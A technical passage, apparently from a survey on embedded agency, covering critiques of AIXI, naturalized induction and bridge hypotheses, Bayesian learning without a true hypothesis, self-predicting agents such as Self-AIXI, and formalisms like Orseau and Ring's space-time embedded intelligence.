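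Emmy is made of the same parts as her surroundings. This casts doubt on assumption 2, that the environment affects memory only through the sensor, and on the rest of assumption 3, that the agent always exists at the next step. For example, a magnet that can wipe a disk on the table can also wipe the robot's disk. If it can, the loop of Biehl and colleagues is a false description of the robot, whatever the robot believes. That also weakens the defence that the loop describes the whole physical system and omits the agent only from the agent's own model.

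An agent's parts can also work against each other. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world. The loop can't represent this conflict, because it compresses everything between memory and action into the single factor $p(a_t\mid m_t)$.

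### Finding oneself in a physical world

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger describes the task as building an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physics it posits. AIXI does not do this; according to Demski and Garrabrant, it models the environment as having a slot that the agent fits into.

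Bensinger proposes that an agent should keep three things separate: its data about itself from introspection, its hypotheses about the physical universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two.

Suppose a robot can look up which way it has just decided to turn. The result, "left" or "right", is an introspective datum. The robot's physical hypothesis describes a circuit board with a wire that is sometimes live and sometimes dead. One bridging hypothesis is that deciding on "left" is the same event as the wire being live. A rival hypothesis is that the wire has nothing to do with the robot's decisions and is live half the time. The robot gives each a probability of 1/2 and puts a voltmeter on its own board. It decides left, left and right, and finds the wire live, live and dead. After these three matches, the first bridging hypothesis has a probability of 8/9, by the same arithmetic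 as for the lamp and the button.

As with the register in the robot's chest, a separated agent could learn this correlation but couldn't identify the wire with the decision. If the two are identified, then when a technician forces the wire live, the robot will find that it has decided to turn left. Bensinger adds that for an agent that can die, a complete bridging hypothesis would also specify which physical states correspond to no data at all, presumably including a melted circuit board.

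Bensinger himself calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" in *Can we do without bridge hypotheses*, partly because it is unclear how to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. Suppose one account of the data has 20 bits of physics and a 5-bit bridge, and another has 15 bits of physics and a 12-bit bridge. If every bit halves the prior probability, the first account is four times as probable as the second. If bits in the bridge count only half as much, the totals become 22.5 and 21, and the second account is nearly three times as probable as the first. When both fit the data equally well, the agent's conclusion depends entirely on how it weighs bridge complexity. Another worry is that a scheme that works for one brain may fail to predict what the agent's data will be like once its visual cortex has expanded onto different chips.

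He still thinks that agents probably need bridges. Learning requires both data and expectations that the data can revise, and an agent that couldn't connect the two couldn't learn from its observations. He names one possible exception, updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever pattern of responses would have seemed wisest beforehand and so has no hypotheses to update. He says he doesn't understand that theory well enough to judge.

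Demski and Garrabrant question whether the three-part structure is right. They do not imagine that babies learn this way. They borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" for hypotheses that each describe a world as if from outside. Such hypotheses seem an odd starting point for Emmy, since all her data come from inside the world.

Caspar Oesterheld traces the difficulty to a mismatch of types. An agent's observations are "mental stuff", such as numbers or strings, but its models of the world contain "physics stuff", such as atoms. His 2017 essay, also called *Naturalized induction*, describes an agent that starts with five equally probable worlds and then makes an observation. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third contains no agent making that observation, so the remaining two get a probability of 1/2 each. The update is easy once we know which worlds contain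 an agent making the observation, but Oesterheld thinks it is hard to specify in general how to find an observer among atoms.

The agent's choice of action can depend on the answer. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two possible worlds each contain an agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and have the same goals. Pressing the button produces 1 unit of utility in the first world and −50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second world is not you, your observations rule that world out, and pressing gains 1. If it counts as you, and the two worlds are equally probable, pressing has an expected utility of $\frac12\cdot1-\frac12\cdot50=-24.5$.

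Oesterheld suspects that there is no objective fact about whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm, since no test seems able to settle it. Comparing outputs isn't enough, because merge sort and insertion sort return the same sorted list by quite different steps. He considers a workaround in which the agent pretends to be something non-physical added to every possible world, and reasons about the physical world through its correlations with this addition, so it doesn't have to locate itself there. However, the agent also keeps caring about worlds that plainly contain no copy of it, so it never presses the button in the example above. Oesterheld isn't sure what to make of the idea.

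### What doesn't depend on computing power

This objection is easily confused with the separate complaint that nobody could ever run AIXI. Some of AIXI's problems do come from its unlimited computing power. For example, Meulemans and colleagues note that it has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles handle this well by putting the agent on the same level of computability as its environments, though the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power.

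The objections to the formalism also apply to agents that need very little computation. The lamp agent has only two hypotheses, and a person could do its updates with a pencil. Its actions still have no causes in its model, and nothing in its loop can erase its memory. Conversely, if Emmy had an infinitely fast computer, she would no longer need to limit how much she thinks, but she would still have to locate that computer in her model of the world, and a magnet could still wipe it.

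Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines intelligence only by way of an agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. They distinguish this from the complaint that nobody would ever run the model. In their example, a programmer makes that complaint about a theorist's abstract model, and the theorist answers that the point is to understand something that will also matter for models people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, and say that solutions to their own puzzles don't need to run either. But they add that sometimes the feature that makes a model intractable also makes it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain.

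They grant that we can learn from AIXI about the part of real agency that resembles Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they think embedded agents also face problems that are "different in kind". This seems right for bridging hypotheses, since an agent can't work out which atoms it consists of just by having more computing power. Their case is less clear for the problem of being smaller than the world. An agent with a few crude hypotheses can be far smaller than its world and still update by Bayes' rule, though none of its hypotheses will be true. How bad that is depends on what Bayesian learning can still achieve when every hypothesis is false.

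### Prediction when every hypothesis is false

It can achieve a fair amount, as Demski and Garrabrant concede. They suggest thinking of each hypothesis as an expert, and of its probability as the agent's trust in that expert. Let $\nu(s_{1:n};a_{1:n})$ be the probability that environment $\nu$ gives to the sensor values $s_{1:n}$ when the agent takes the actions $a_{1:n}$. The inequality behind the convergence theorem holds for every environment on the agent's list, true or false, because the mixture $\xi$ is a weighted sum of such probabilities:

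$$\xi(s_{1:n};a_{1:n})\;\ge\;w(\nu)\,\nu(s_{1:n};a_{1:n})$$

Measure loss in bits, so that a predictor who gave probability $p$ to what actually happened loses $\log_2(1/p)$. Taking logarithms then gives the bounded-loss guarantee:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(s_{1:n};a_{1:n})}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(s_{1:n};a_{1:n})}+\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

However long the agent runs, its total loss exceeds that of any expert $\nu$ on its list by at most $\log_2(1/w(\nu))$ bits, where $w(\nu)$ is the expert's prior probability. For an expert with a prior probability of 1/1024, the limit is ten bits. The inequality doesn't include the true environment, so it holds whatever produces the sensor values.

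For AIXI, the experts include every computable way of predicting percepts from actions, so AIXI competes with every computable predictor even in a world that no computer could simulate. Demski and Garrabrant therefore argue that AIXI assumes that all possible algorithms are computable, and they object to the common description of it as assuming that the world is computable. The guarantee is strong when the data come from a short program. For any deterministic computable sequence of zeros and ones, the universal predictor makes only finitely many mistakes, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) bounds their number by a multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence.

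But an agent that does nearly as well as the best expert can still do badly if all the experts are bad. Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time, and the agent has only two hypotheses, "on three quarters of the time" and "on one quarter of the time", with equal prior probabilities. Each "on" triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each "off" divides them by three. The odds are therefore 243 to 1 for the first hypothesis when there have been five more ons than offs, and 243 to 1 against it when there have been five more offs than ons. The difference between the two counts is a random walk that keeps returning to both of these values for ever, so the agent repeatedly becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis and then of the other.

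The guarantee holds, and the agent is never more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses. But it keeps falling behind a predictor that knows the lamp is fair, by an average of about 0.21 bits per reading. Most of the time it expects the lamp to be on either about 75% or about 25% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%. Demski and Garrabrant list these failures among those possible without a grain of truth: the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of simple statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily far off.

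The oscillation here is endless only because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. With a third hypothesis, "on 60% of the time", the agent would settle on that one and lose only about 0.03 bits per reading. More generally, according to *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Bayesian inference with a false model still tends, under fairly broad conditions, to concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, measured by the expected number of extra bits lost per observation.

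However, the same paper shows that Bayesian inference can fail in classification, the task of sorting cases into categories, and remarks that it "has never been designed to work under misspecification" (with the truth missing from the model). *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) finds a similar failure in fitting linear models to data, although inference works in the matching experiment with a correct model. The predictions from inference with the false model can even end up far from those of every hypothesis in the model. These are ordinary statistical problems with no embedded agent in them, so the danger of a false model is not peculiar to Emmy, though she has less hope of avoiding it.

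Demski and Garrabrant's list also includes bad estimates of hidden variables and mistakes about what causes what, and an agent can make both kinds of error while predicting well. Suppose the robot is trying to work out whether its left wheel is worn. The wheel is sound, but the floor is wet, which makes the wheel slip half the time, as a worn wheel would. The robot has no hypotheses about floors, so it soon becomes almost certain that the wheel is worn, and it predicts the next slip well. It then replaces the wheel and expects to slip a tenth of the time, but it still slips half the time because the floor is wet.

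Such errors matter to an agent because it has to act, and the bounded-loss guarantee covers only predictions of what follows the actions it takes. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well when the true environment is missing from its class. They cite two optimality results for actions, both of which assume a grain of truth. One is the result for Thompson sampling, and the other is that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward under its own prior, which is nearly its definition.

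## Agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts

Some people who accept the criticism of AIXI propose keeping Bayes' rule but changing what the agent predicts. In the separated agent's model, actions have no causes and no probabilities. If the agent instead gives each possible next action a probability based on the history so far, it can learn about its own behaviour the same way it learns about the lamp.

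Self-prediction could save an agent a lot of planning, since it wouldn't have to work out its whole future again at every step. It could also help the agent predict other agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if another robot has expectations about what you will do, you can't model that robot accurately without modelling yourself.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes Self-AIXI, an agent meant to need less computation for planning than AIXI. AIXI searches through every plan before each action and starts over after each percept. Game-playing programs such as MuZero waste less computation because they learn to predict the moves that their own search recommends and use those predictions to guide the next search. Self-AIXI takes this idea to the extreme by searching only one action ahead.

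It keeps the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid h_{1:t})=\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of policies that the agent thinks it may be running, and $\omega(\pi)$ is the prior probability of each. Actions change only the weights of the policies, and percepts change only the weights of the environments. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action

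$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$ is the future reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It therefore improves on its predicted behaviour by a single action. That action joins the history and $\zeta$ learns from it. If $\mathcal P$ is rich enough, $\zeta$ comes to expect further improvements of the same kind.

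Suppose Self-AIXI's prior gives equal weight to two policies for the button, "press with probability 0.9" and "press with probability 0.1". It predicts a press with probability 0.5. Pressing has the higher expected reward, so it presses, and the weight of the first policy rises to 0.9. Its predicted probability of a second press is now $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. This probability never rises above 0.9, however often the agent presses, because neither policy presses with a higher probability.

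So the agent also needs a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is in $\mathcal P$, and leave the choice of a suitable $\mathcal P$ to later work. With one further assumption, they prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

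The further assumption, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is the weak point. It concerns the gap between the best value the agent could attain and the value of behaving as it predicts. Roughly, this gap must not be much larger after an action the agent avoids than after the action it takes. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this essentially assumes the conclusion. In his counterexample, an agent on an island would like to be on the next one and is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't certain that, once in the water, it would choose to swim rather than sink.

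Suppose the agent has one chance to jump, and that staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1, and drowning 0. If the agent predicts only a 40% chance that it will swim after jumping, it values the jump at 0.4 and stays. If it had jumped, it would have compared swimming with sinking and chosen to swim, but it never learns this. AIXI would choose both moves together, so it would value the jump at 1 and take it. The gap between the two agents' values is 0 for staying and 0.6 for jumping, which the assumption rules out.

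Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a more transparent one, that the agent is nearly certain to follow its own policy. He has since marked the resulting theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. Kim and Lee avoid the assumption by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. Given a grain of truth, its value eventually comes within a chosen small margin of the best still attainable. A random jump into water would show the agent that it can swim, but a random action once it is in the water might drown it.

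Uncertainty about one's own later choices isn't always a defect. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares Self-AIXI to human planners, who plan without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow. Wyeth prefers looking one step ahead for a related reason. An agent that plans its whole future assumes it will control all its later actions, but a robot in a radioactive room, for example, may not.

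### One mixture for both

Self-AIXI has beliefs about itself and beliefs about its environment, but the two never affect each other. If it finds itself pressing the button, it learns that it is the sort of agent that presses the button, but nothing about the lamp. Meulemans and colleagues therefore still count it as a separated agent.

Joint AIXI, the variant whose learning failures Wyeth and Hutter proved, applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole interleaved history $a_1s_1a_2s_2\dots$, as though a single program had generated both the actions and the percepts. Self-AIXI's beliefs correspond to the special case in which every hypothesis consists of a policy and an environment with independent prior weights, $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$. To choose an action, joint AIXI conditions on each action it might take, computes the probabilities of the percepts that would follow, and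 plans optimally with them. Wyeth and Hutter call this the most direct way to embed AIXI, and note that people had usually assumed without proof that it would fail.

Meulemans and colleagues generalise the idea to any countable class of universes. Their embedded Bayesian agent gives each universe $\lambda$ a prior weight $w(\lambda)$, and each universe gives probabilities to the agent's next action as well as to the next percept. The agent's predictions come from the mixture $\rho$, and the weights change twice in every step. When the agent acts,

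$$\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$

and when the percept arrives,

$$\rho(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{1:t})=w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\lambda(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\rho(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

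The first prediction, $\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, is the agent's self-model. The second pair of equations has the same form as the separated agent's rule, except that its weights have already been updated on the action.

Take two universes with prior probability 1/2 each. In universe 1, the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 and the lamp follows the button. In universe 2, the agent presses with probability 0.1 and the lamp is random. The self-model predicts a press with probability $\frac12\cdot0.9+\frac12\cdot0.1=0.5$. The agent presses, and before the lamp has done anything,

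$$w(1\mid\text{press})=0.5\times\frac{0.9}{0.5}=0.9$$

The predicted chance that the lamp comes on is now $0.9\cdot1+0.1\cdot0.5=0.95$. A separated agent with the same two ideas about the lamp would still give each of them probability 1/2 and predict "on" with probability 0.75.

| After one press, before the lamp responds | Belief that it usually presses | Belief that the lamp follows the button | Predicted chance of "on" |
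|---|---|---|---|
| Separated agent | none | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Self-AIXI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The policy factor cancelled out of the separated agent's calculation, but it does not cancel out of the embedded agent's. After the actions press, press and leave, with the lamp matching each time, the separated agent's belief in "follow" was 8/9. The embedded agent's belief in universe 1 is 72/73, because its actions alone favour that universe by nine to one. If the embedded agent had left the button alone three times and the lamp had stayed off, it would give universe 1 a probability of only about 1%, even though the lamp had matched the button every time.

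### Where the difference comes from

An agent that predicts its own actions doesn't necessarily treat them as evidence about the lamp. Suppose it considers four universes, one for each combination of pressing habit and kind of lamp, and gives each a probability of 1/4. A press then changes its belief about its habit but leaves its belief about the lamp at 1/2. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs decoupled, meaning that $w(\lambda)=w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every universe $\lambda$ made of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$. They prove that, with decoupled priors and universes that rule nothing out, their agents behave exactly like separated ones. The distinctive behavior of their agents therefore comes from correlation between policies and environments in the prior.

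They measure this correlation, for a given universe, by

$$S(\lambda,w)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

In the example with two universes, $w(\lambda)$, $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ are each 1/2, so $S$ is one bit. This is also the difference between the bounds on the agent's total extra prediction loss, $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, which are one bit for the joint prior and two for the decoupled one. The bound can be loose, but if the universe is drawn at random from the agent's prior, the joint mixture predicts at least as well on average as its decoupled counterpart. For the first press and lamp reading, the advantage is about 0.17 bits.

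But the prior has to be right about the correlation. A prior over all four universes could give 0.45 to each of the original two and 0.05 to each of the others. If the truth is one of the favoured pair, the bound on the loss is then 1.15 bits instead of 2. If the truth is one of the others, such as the universe where the agent usually presses and the lamp is random, the bound is 4.3 bits.

Leaving out that last universe can make the agent increasingly certain of something false. In an example with the original two universes, the lamp in universe 1 now follows the button only 90% of the time, and the real lamp is random. The agent wants the lamp on in the next step, so it always presses. Every press multiplies the odds of universe 1 by 9. A lit lamp multiplies them by a further 1.8 and a dark lamp by 0.2, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 even when the lamp stays dark. The agent therefore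 becomes ever more certain that the lamp follows the button, whatever the lamp does. A separated agent with the same readings would soon conclude that the lamp was random.

The error arises because both hypotheses are false about the agent, which presses every time. Still, the example shows that an agent that updates on its own actions needs a good theory of itself even to learn about a lamp. Meulemans and colleagues raise a related worry about exploration. Their kind of agent can believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward. It then never departs, so it never discovers its mistake. They prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior makes exactly that policy look best.

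Another objection is that the embedded agent is really a separated agent. Its predictions $\rho(s_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ take a history and an action and return probabilities for percepts, as an environment does. A separated agent with this environment as its only hypothesis would make the same predictions and, if it planned optimally, the same choices. Meulemans and colleagues grant this but answer that such an agent would be certain of its environment, whereas theirs is uncertain which universe it is in. This difference matters for agents that explore by Thompson sampling, because they act on a hypothesis drawn from their beliefs. For an agent that simply plans optimally, the objection seems right about behaviour, and the argument for universes has to be that they are a better way to arrive at those predictions.

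### Similar agents and simple universes

In the lamp example, the correlation between the agent and its environment was assumed. Meulemans and colleagues think that real correlations come mostly from functional similarity, meaning that an agent's policy contains information about its environment because other agents there work in a similar way. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as do AI systems built from the same base model and animals that share genes. Unrelated agents may also arrive separately at the same solution to the same problem.

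Recall the two robots that run the same program, with the same memories, in identical rooms. Suppose that each robot's lamp is connected to the other robot's button. A robot that has never seen its counterpart act can still find its own press informative, since universes in which the program presses in such a room gain weight, and in those universes the other robot presses too. It predicts that its lamp will come on, although its press did nothing to light it. (Whether it should press in order to receive this good news is a question for decision theory.)

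A prior that favours short programs produces correlations of this sort without anyone having to put them in. Suppose the robots' program takes 1,000 bits to write down, and the rooms and wiring take another 200. As a separate policy and environment, the description needs 1,000 bits for the robot and 1,200 for the surroundings, which include the other robot. A program for the whole universe can state the robots' program once and run it twice, so it needs little more than 1,200. With weights of the form $2^{-\ell}$, the joint description gets roughly $2^{1000}$ times the weight of the separate ones. $S$ is therefore about 1,000 bits, or in general

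$$S\approx K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda)$$

up to a constant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior is always coupled, whichever universal machine defines it, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. There is also no upper limit on $S$. The proof relies on a family of universes that they describe as contrived, but they extend the result to policies and environments built from shared subroutines, provided that one can recover the subroutines from the behaviour. Neither theorem says how strong the correlation is between an ordinary robot and an ordinary lamp.

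Wyeth doubts that the choice between one joint mixture and two separate ones matters much. When hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle (a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device), the joint mixture contains the pair of separate mixtures as one of its hypotheses. The separate mixtures contain the joint mixture's predictions of actions as one policy and its predictions of percepts as one environment. The two approaches therefore give any history the same probability up to a constant factor. Wyeth calls the difference "epistemic but not ontological" because Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and the joint agent can learn that it isn't.

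This is compatible with the unlimited $S$, because heavily correlated weights can still add up to much the same predictions. If the constant is $2^{30}$, the agent with separate mixtures loses at most 30 bits more than the joint one over its whole life, which is negligible over a million steps. But an agent that meets its copy once, early on, could lose many of those bits in the one prediction that matters. Under Wyeth's result, then, functional similarity gives an agent only a head start in prediction, but that head start can still be important.

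### Foundation models as joint predictors

Meulemans and colleagues see foundation models, the large networks behind current AI systems, as a practical counterpart to their mixture. Many of these models learn to predict the next item in a sequence, which may be an observation from the world or an action by the system, so a single network predicts both, as $\rho$ does. Such models also supply conditional probabilities, which the embedded agent uses to judge its actions.

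The embedded agent starts with a prior over all possible universes and updates it exactly over one unbroken life. A foundation model instead adjusts its weights gradually on huge collections of separate episodes. After training, it adapts to its current situation only through the text or data in its input. Meulemans and colleagues say it is an open problem whether this can approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior. They also expect practical models to lack a grain of truth.

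Several of the same researchers have tried the idea on a small scale. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) built what they call a practical approximation of embedded Bayesian agents. The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1.

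Each agent has one small recurrent network that predicts its observations, its rewards and its own actions. It first learns from 200,000 games between players with random fixed strategies. To choose an action $a$ after history $h$, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, estimates the value $\hat Q(h,a)$ of each action, and adjusts its own predicted behaviour $p$:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto p(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big),\qquad \beta=0.01$$

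An action worth ten points more than its alternative gains only about 10% in relative probability. After 20,000 games, a new network trains on all the games so far, and the cycle repeats for 30 phases. As in Self-AIXI, the self-model learns each small improvement, and the next improvement builds on it.

The agents played half of their games against another learner and half against random fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced. The learners came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, or gave the agents information identifying the opponent, both learners ended up defecting. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that has to work out what kind of opponent it faces during the game adapts to what it sees, and an opponent can exploit this to push it into cooperating. When two agents do this to each other,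 both become more cooperative.

Joint prediction doesn't seem to be the cause. Weis and colleagues ran the same experiment with advantage actor-critic, a standard method whose agents learn which actions lead to reward without predicting their observations, and those agents also learned to cooperate. When agents already trained to exploit others were paired, some of the actor-critic pairs drifted back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They didn't compare a joint network with separate networks for actions and percepts, so the experiment shows that a self-predicting agent of this kind can learn, but not that updating on its own actions helps it.

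### The channels stay fixed

All three designs drop the fourth assumption of the perception-action loop, that the agent doesn't model its own policy. They keep the first, that the agent's possible actions and sensor values are fixed and known. The history still has the form $a_1s_1a_2s_2\dots$, and the agent knows from the start which symbols are its actions and which are its percepts.

A universe may be a program that simulates the robot's circuit board and reads each action off a wire, so it can contain something like Bensinger's bridging hypothesis. But the robot can test the program only by comparing its output with a log of actions and percepts, and the robot's calculations assume that this log is complete and correct. Even if the program simulates a magnet wiping the robot's disk, the real robot would still update on its full history, as if no magnet could erase it. Meulemans and colleagues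 also leave open how an agent could safely change its own decision algorithm. A robot that gains a second arm halfway through its life needs a new class of universes, because none of the old ones gives any probability to moving the new arm.

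## Agents that are computed by the world they model

Some researchers conclude that the channels themselves must be removed. If the robot's program, its memory and the signal to its motor are all physical states, then anything that computes the physics already computes what the robot does. A model of such a world needs no separate input for actions from outside, and a second arm is only a rearrangement of matter. Three formalisms are based on this view. They differ mainly in whether the model of the world belongs to a designer choosing a program, a theorist studying the program's limits, or the agent itself.

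### A string of bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, take away the separated agent's privileges one at a time. They start from Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's expected reward over environments with AIXI's simplicity weights. AIXI therefore has the highest score, but it would compute for ever and never act. From there they proceed as follows:

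1. They limit the agent's resources, as Stuart Russell had done in his work on bounded optimality. The agent has a fixed number of computation steps per turn and a fixed amount of memory. In each turn it outputs an action and the program it will run in the next turn, and if it runs out of time, default values take their place.
2. They move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. A separate computer, with no limits for the moment, still runs the program.
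3. They let the environment run the program too. The separate computer disappears, and the agent gets whatever computation the environment provides.

The channels become redundant at the second step. An environment that can read and write the agent's memory can put an observation there directly and look up the action in the same place. Orseau and Ring therefore drop both from the notation and keep only $\pi_t$, the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $t$. The best agent of a given length is then

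$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

Here $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, $\rho$ is the designer's best estimate of how the world behaves, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the $\gamma_t$ are discount weights. The length limit applies only to the initial program, which might otherwise be infinitely long. The world may later enlarge, shrink or overwrite the program.

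AIXI's planning equation has a maximum at every step, but this formula has only one, at the beginning. Everything after that is a sum, because the world's dynamics determine what the program does. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent and is used by the machine like any other working memory.

They also describe an agent in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 while the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

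Suppose the designer has two candidate programs. The first does nothing, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.9. The second uses the first step to build a shield. With probability 0.8 it succeeds and its heart is safe from then on, but if it fails, the heart is lost. Over three equally weighted steps, the idle program has value $(0.9+0.81+0.729)/3\approx0.81$ and the shield-builder 0.8. Over ten steps, the idle program's value falls to about 0.59, while the shield-builder's is still 0.8. The designer can make this comparison even though neither program contains a utility function, a forecast or a model of itself.

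Orseau and Ring handle self-reference in the same way, by comparing the values of whole programs. When an embedded agent computes the consequences of its actions, the computing changes the world, so the calculation is partly about itself. The best program deals with this to whatever extent increases its value, and Orseau and Ring don't prescribe a method.

This makes the formula a guide for designers. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the real choice is made by whatever process writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers, and that the programmers are part of the world too. But the formula treats $\pi_1$ as a free variable without causes, just as the separated agent treats its actions. The programmer, instead of the robot, is now treated as outside the world, and the formula gives a robot that is already running no guidance on what to believe.

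Wyeth and Hutter think that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. For example, a two-by-two block of live cells never changes on an otherwise empty Game of Life grid, so if that block counts as the heart, it is an optimal agent by itself. Orseau and Ring can answer that an agent would have to do more on a grid full of gliders, where they expect survival to require learning. They concede that hiding the interaction loop makes it harder to reason about what the agent does, and that we know very little about $\rho$.

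Once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, some environment gives that agent reward 0 forever, whatever it does, and gives all other agents reward 1. The separated agent also faced classes of environments in which no policy was self-optimizing, but that was because the first press of a button was irreversible, not because of which program the agent was.

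An agent that reasons about its own successors has further difficulties. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who consider Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the usual one. They show, in a model based on formal logic, that an agent that reasons naively about its future versions can put off an important task for ever. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually, and concludes that its successor will do it. The agent leaves the button alone, its successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. A designer comparing whole programs would give this one a low value, but the program can't rely on the designer's view.

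### Limits that come from being inside

Orseau and Ring's agent gets all its memory and computing time from its world, but they did not study how the resulting limits affect learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. The big world hypothesis is that the world is bigger than any agent in it, so an agent does best to keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. Earlier researchers modeled this by imposing a limit on the agent, for example on its memory or energy use. Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the agent's place in the world.

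Their worlds resemble the Game of Life, which they use as an example. A world has infinitely many cells, only finitely many of which are non-blank at any time. Every cell follows the same rule, which depends on a finite neighbourhood, and the world can simulate any algorithm. An agent consists of three groups of cells, which hold its input $x$, its output $y$ and its internal state $\theta$. The output is $y=\pi(x;\theta)$ and the next internal state is $\theta'=u(x;\theta)$. The functions $\pi$ and $u$ describe what the world's own rule does to those cells over some number of steps, and nothing outside the world applies them.

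The state of the internal cells after $k$ steps depends on those cells and on a boundary around them, which usually grows with $k$. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's state one step ahead depends on a 3×3 block, and its state two steps ahead depends on a 5×5 block. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the boundary is exactly the input cells for some $k$, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observed environment, which restores the perception-action loop. Whether the environment affects memory only through the sensor, which was previously an assumption, therefore depends on the pattern of cells. A robot whose disk can be altered by a nearby magnet doesn't meet this condition unless the magnetic field counts as one of the robot's inputs.

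An agent made of the world's cells has limited capacity without any separate assumption. With ten internal cells that each take two possible values, it has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 updates and repeat itself from then on, so it can't produce any pattern with a longer period. More cells would raise this limit, but the world always has more cells than the agent. The agent also can't observe the world at as fine a resolution as the world's own cells, and the world may take many steps to simulate one of the agent's updates. The environment keeps running while the agent computes its next action, whereas in the standard loop it stays fixed until the agent acts.

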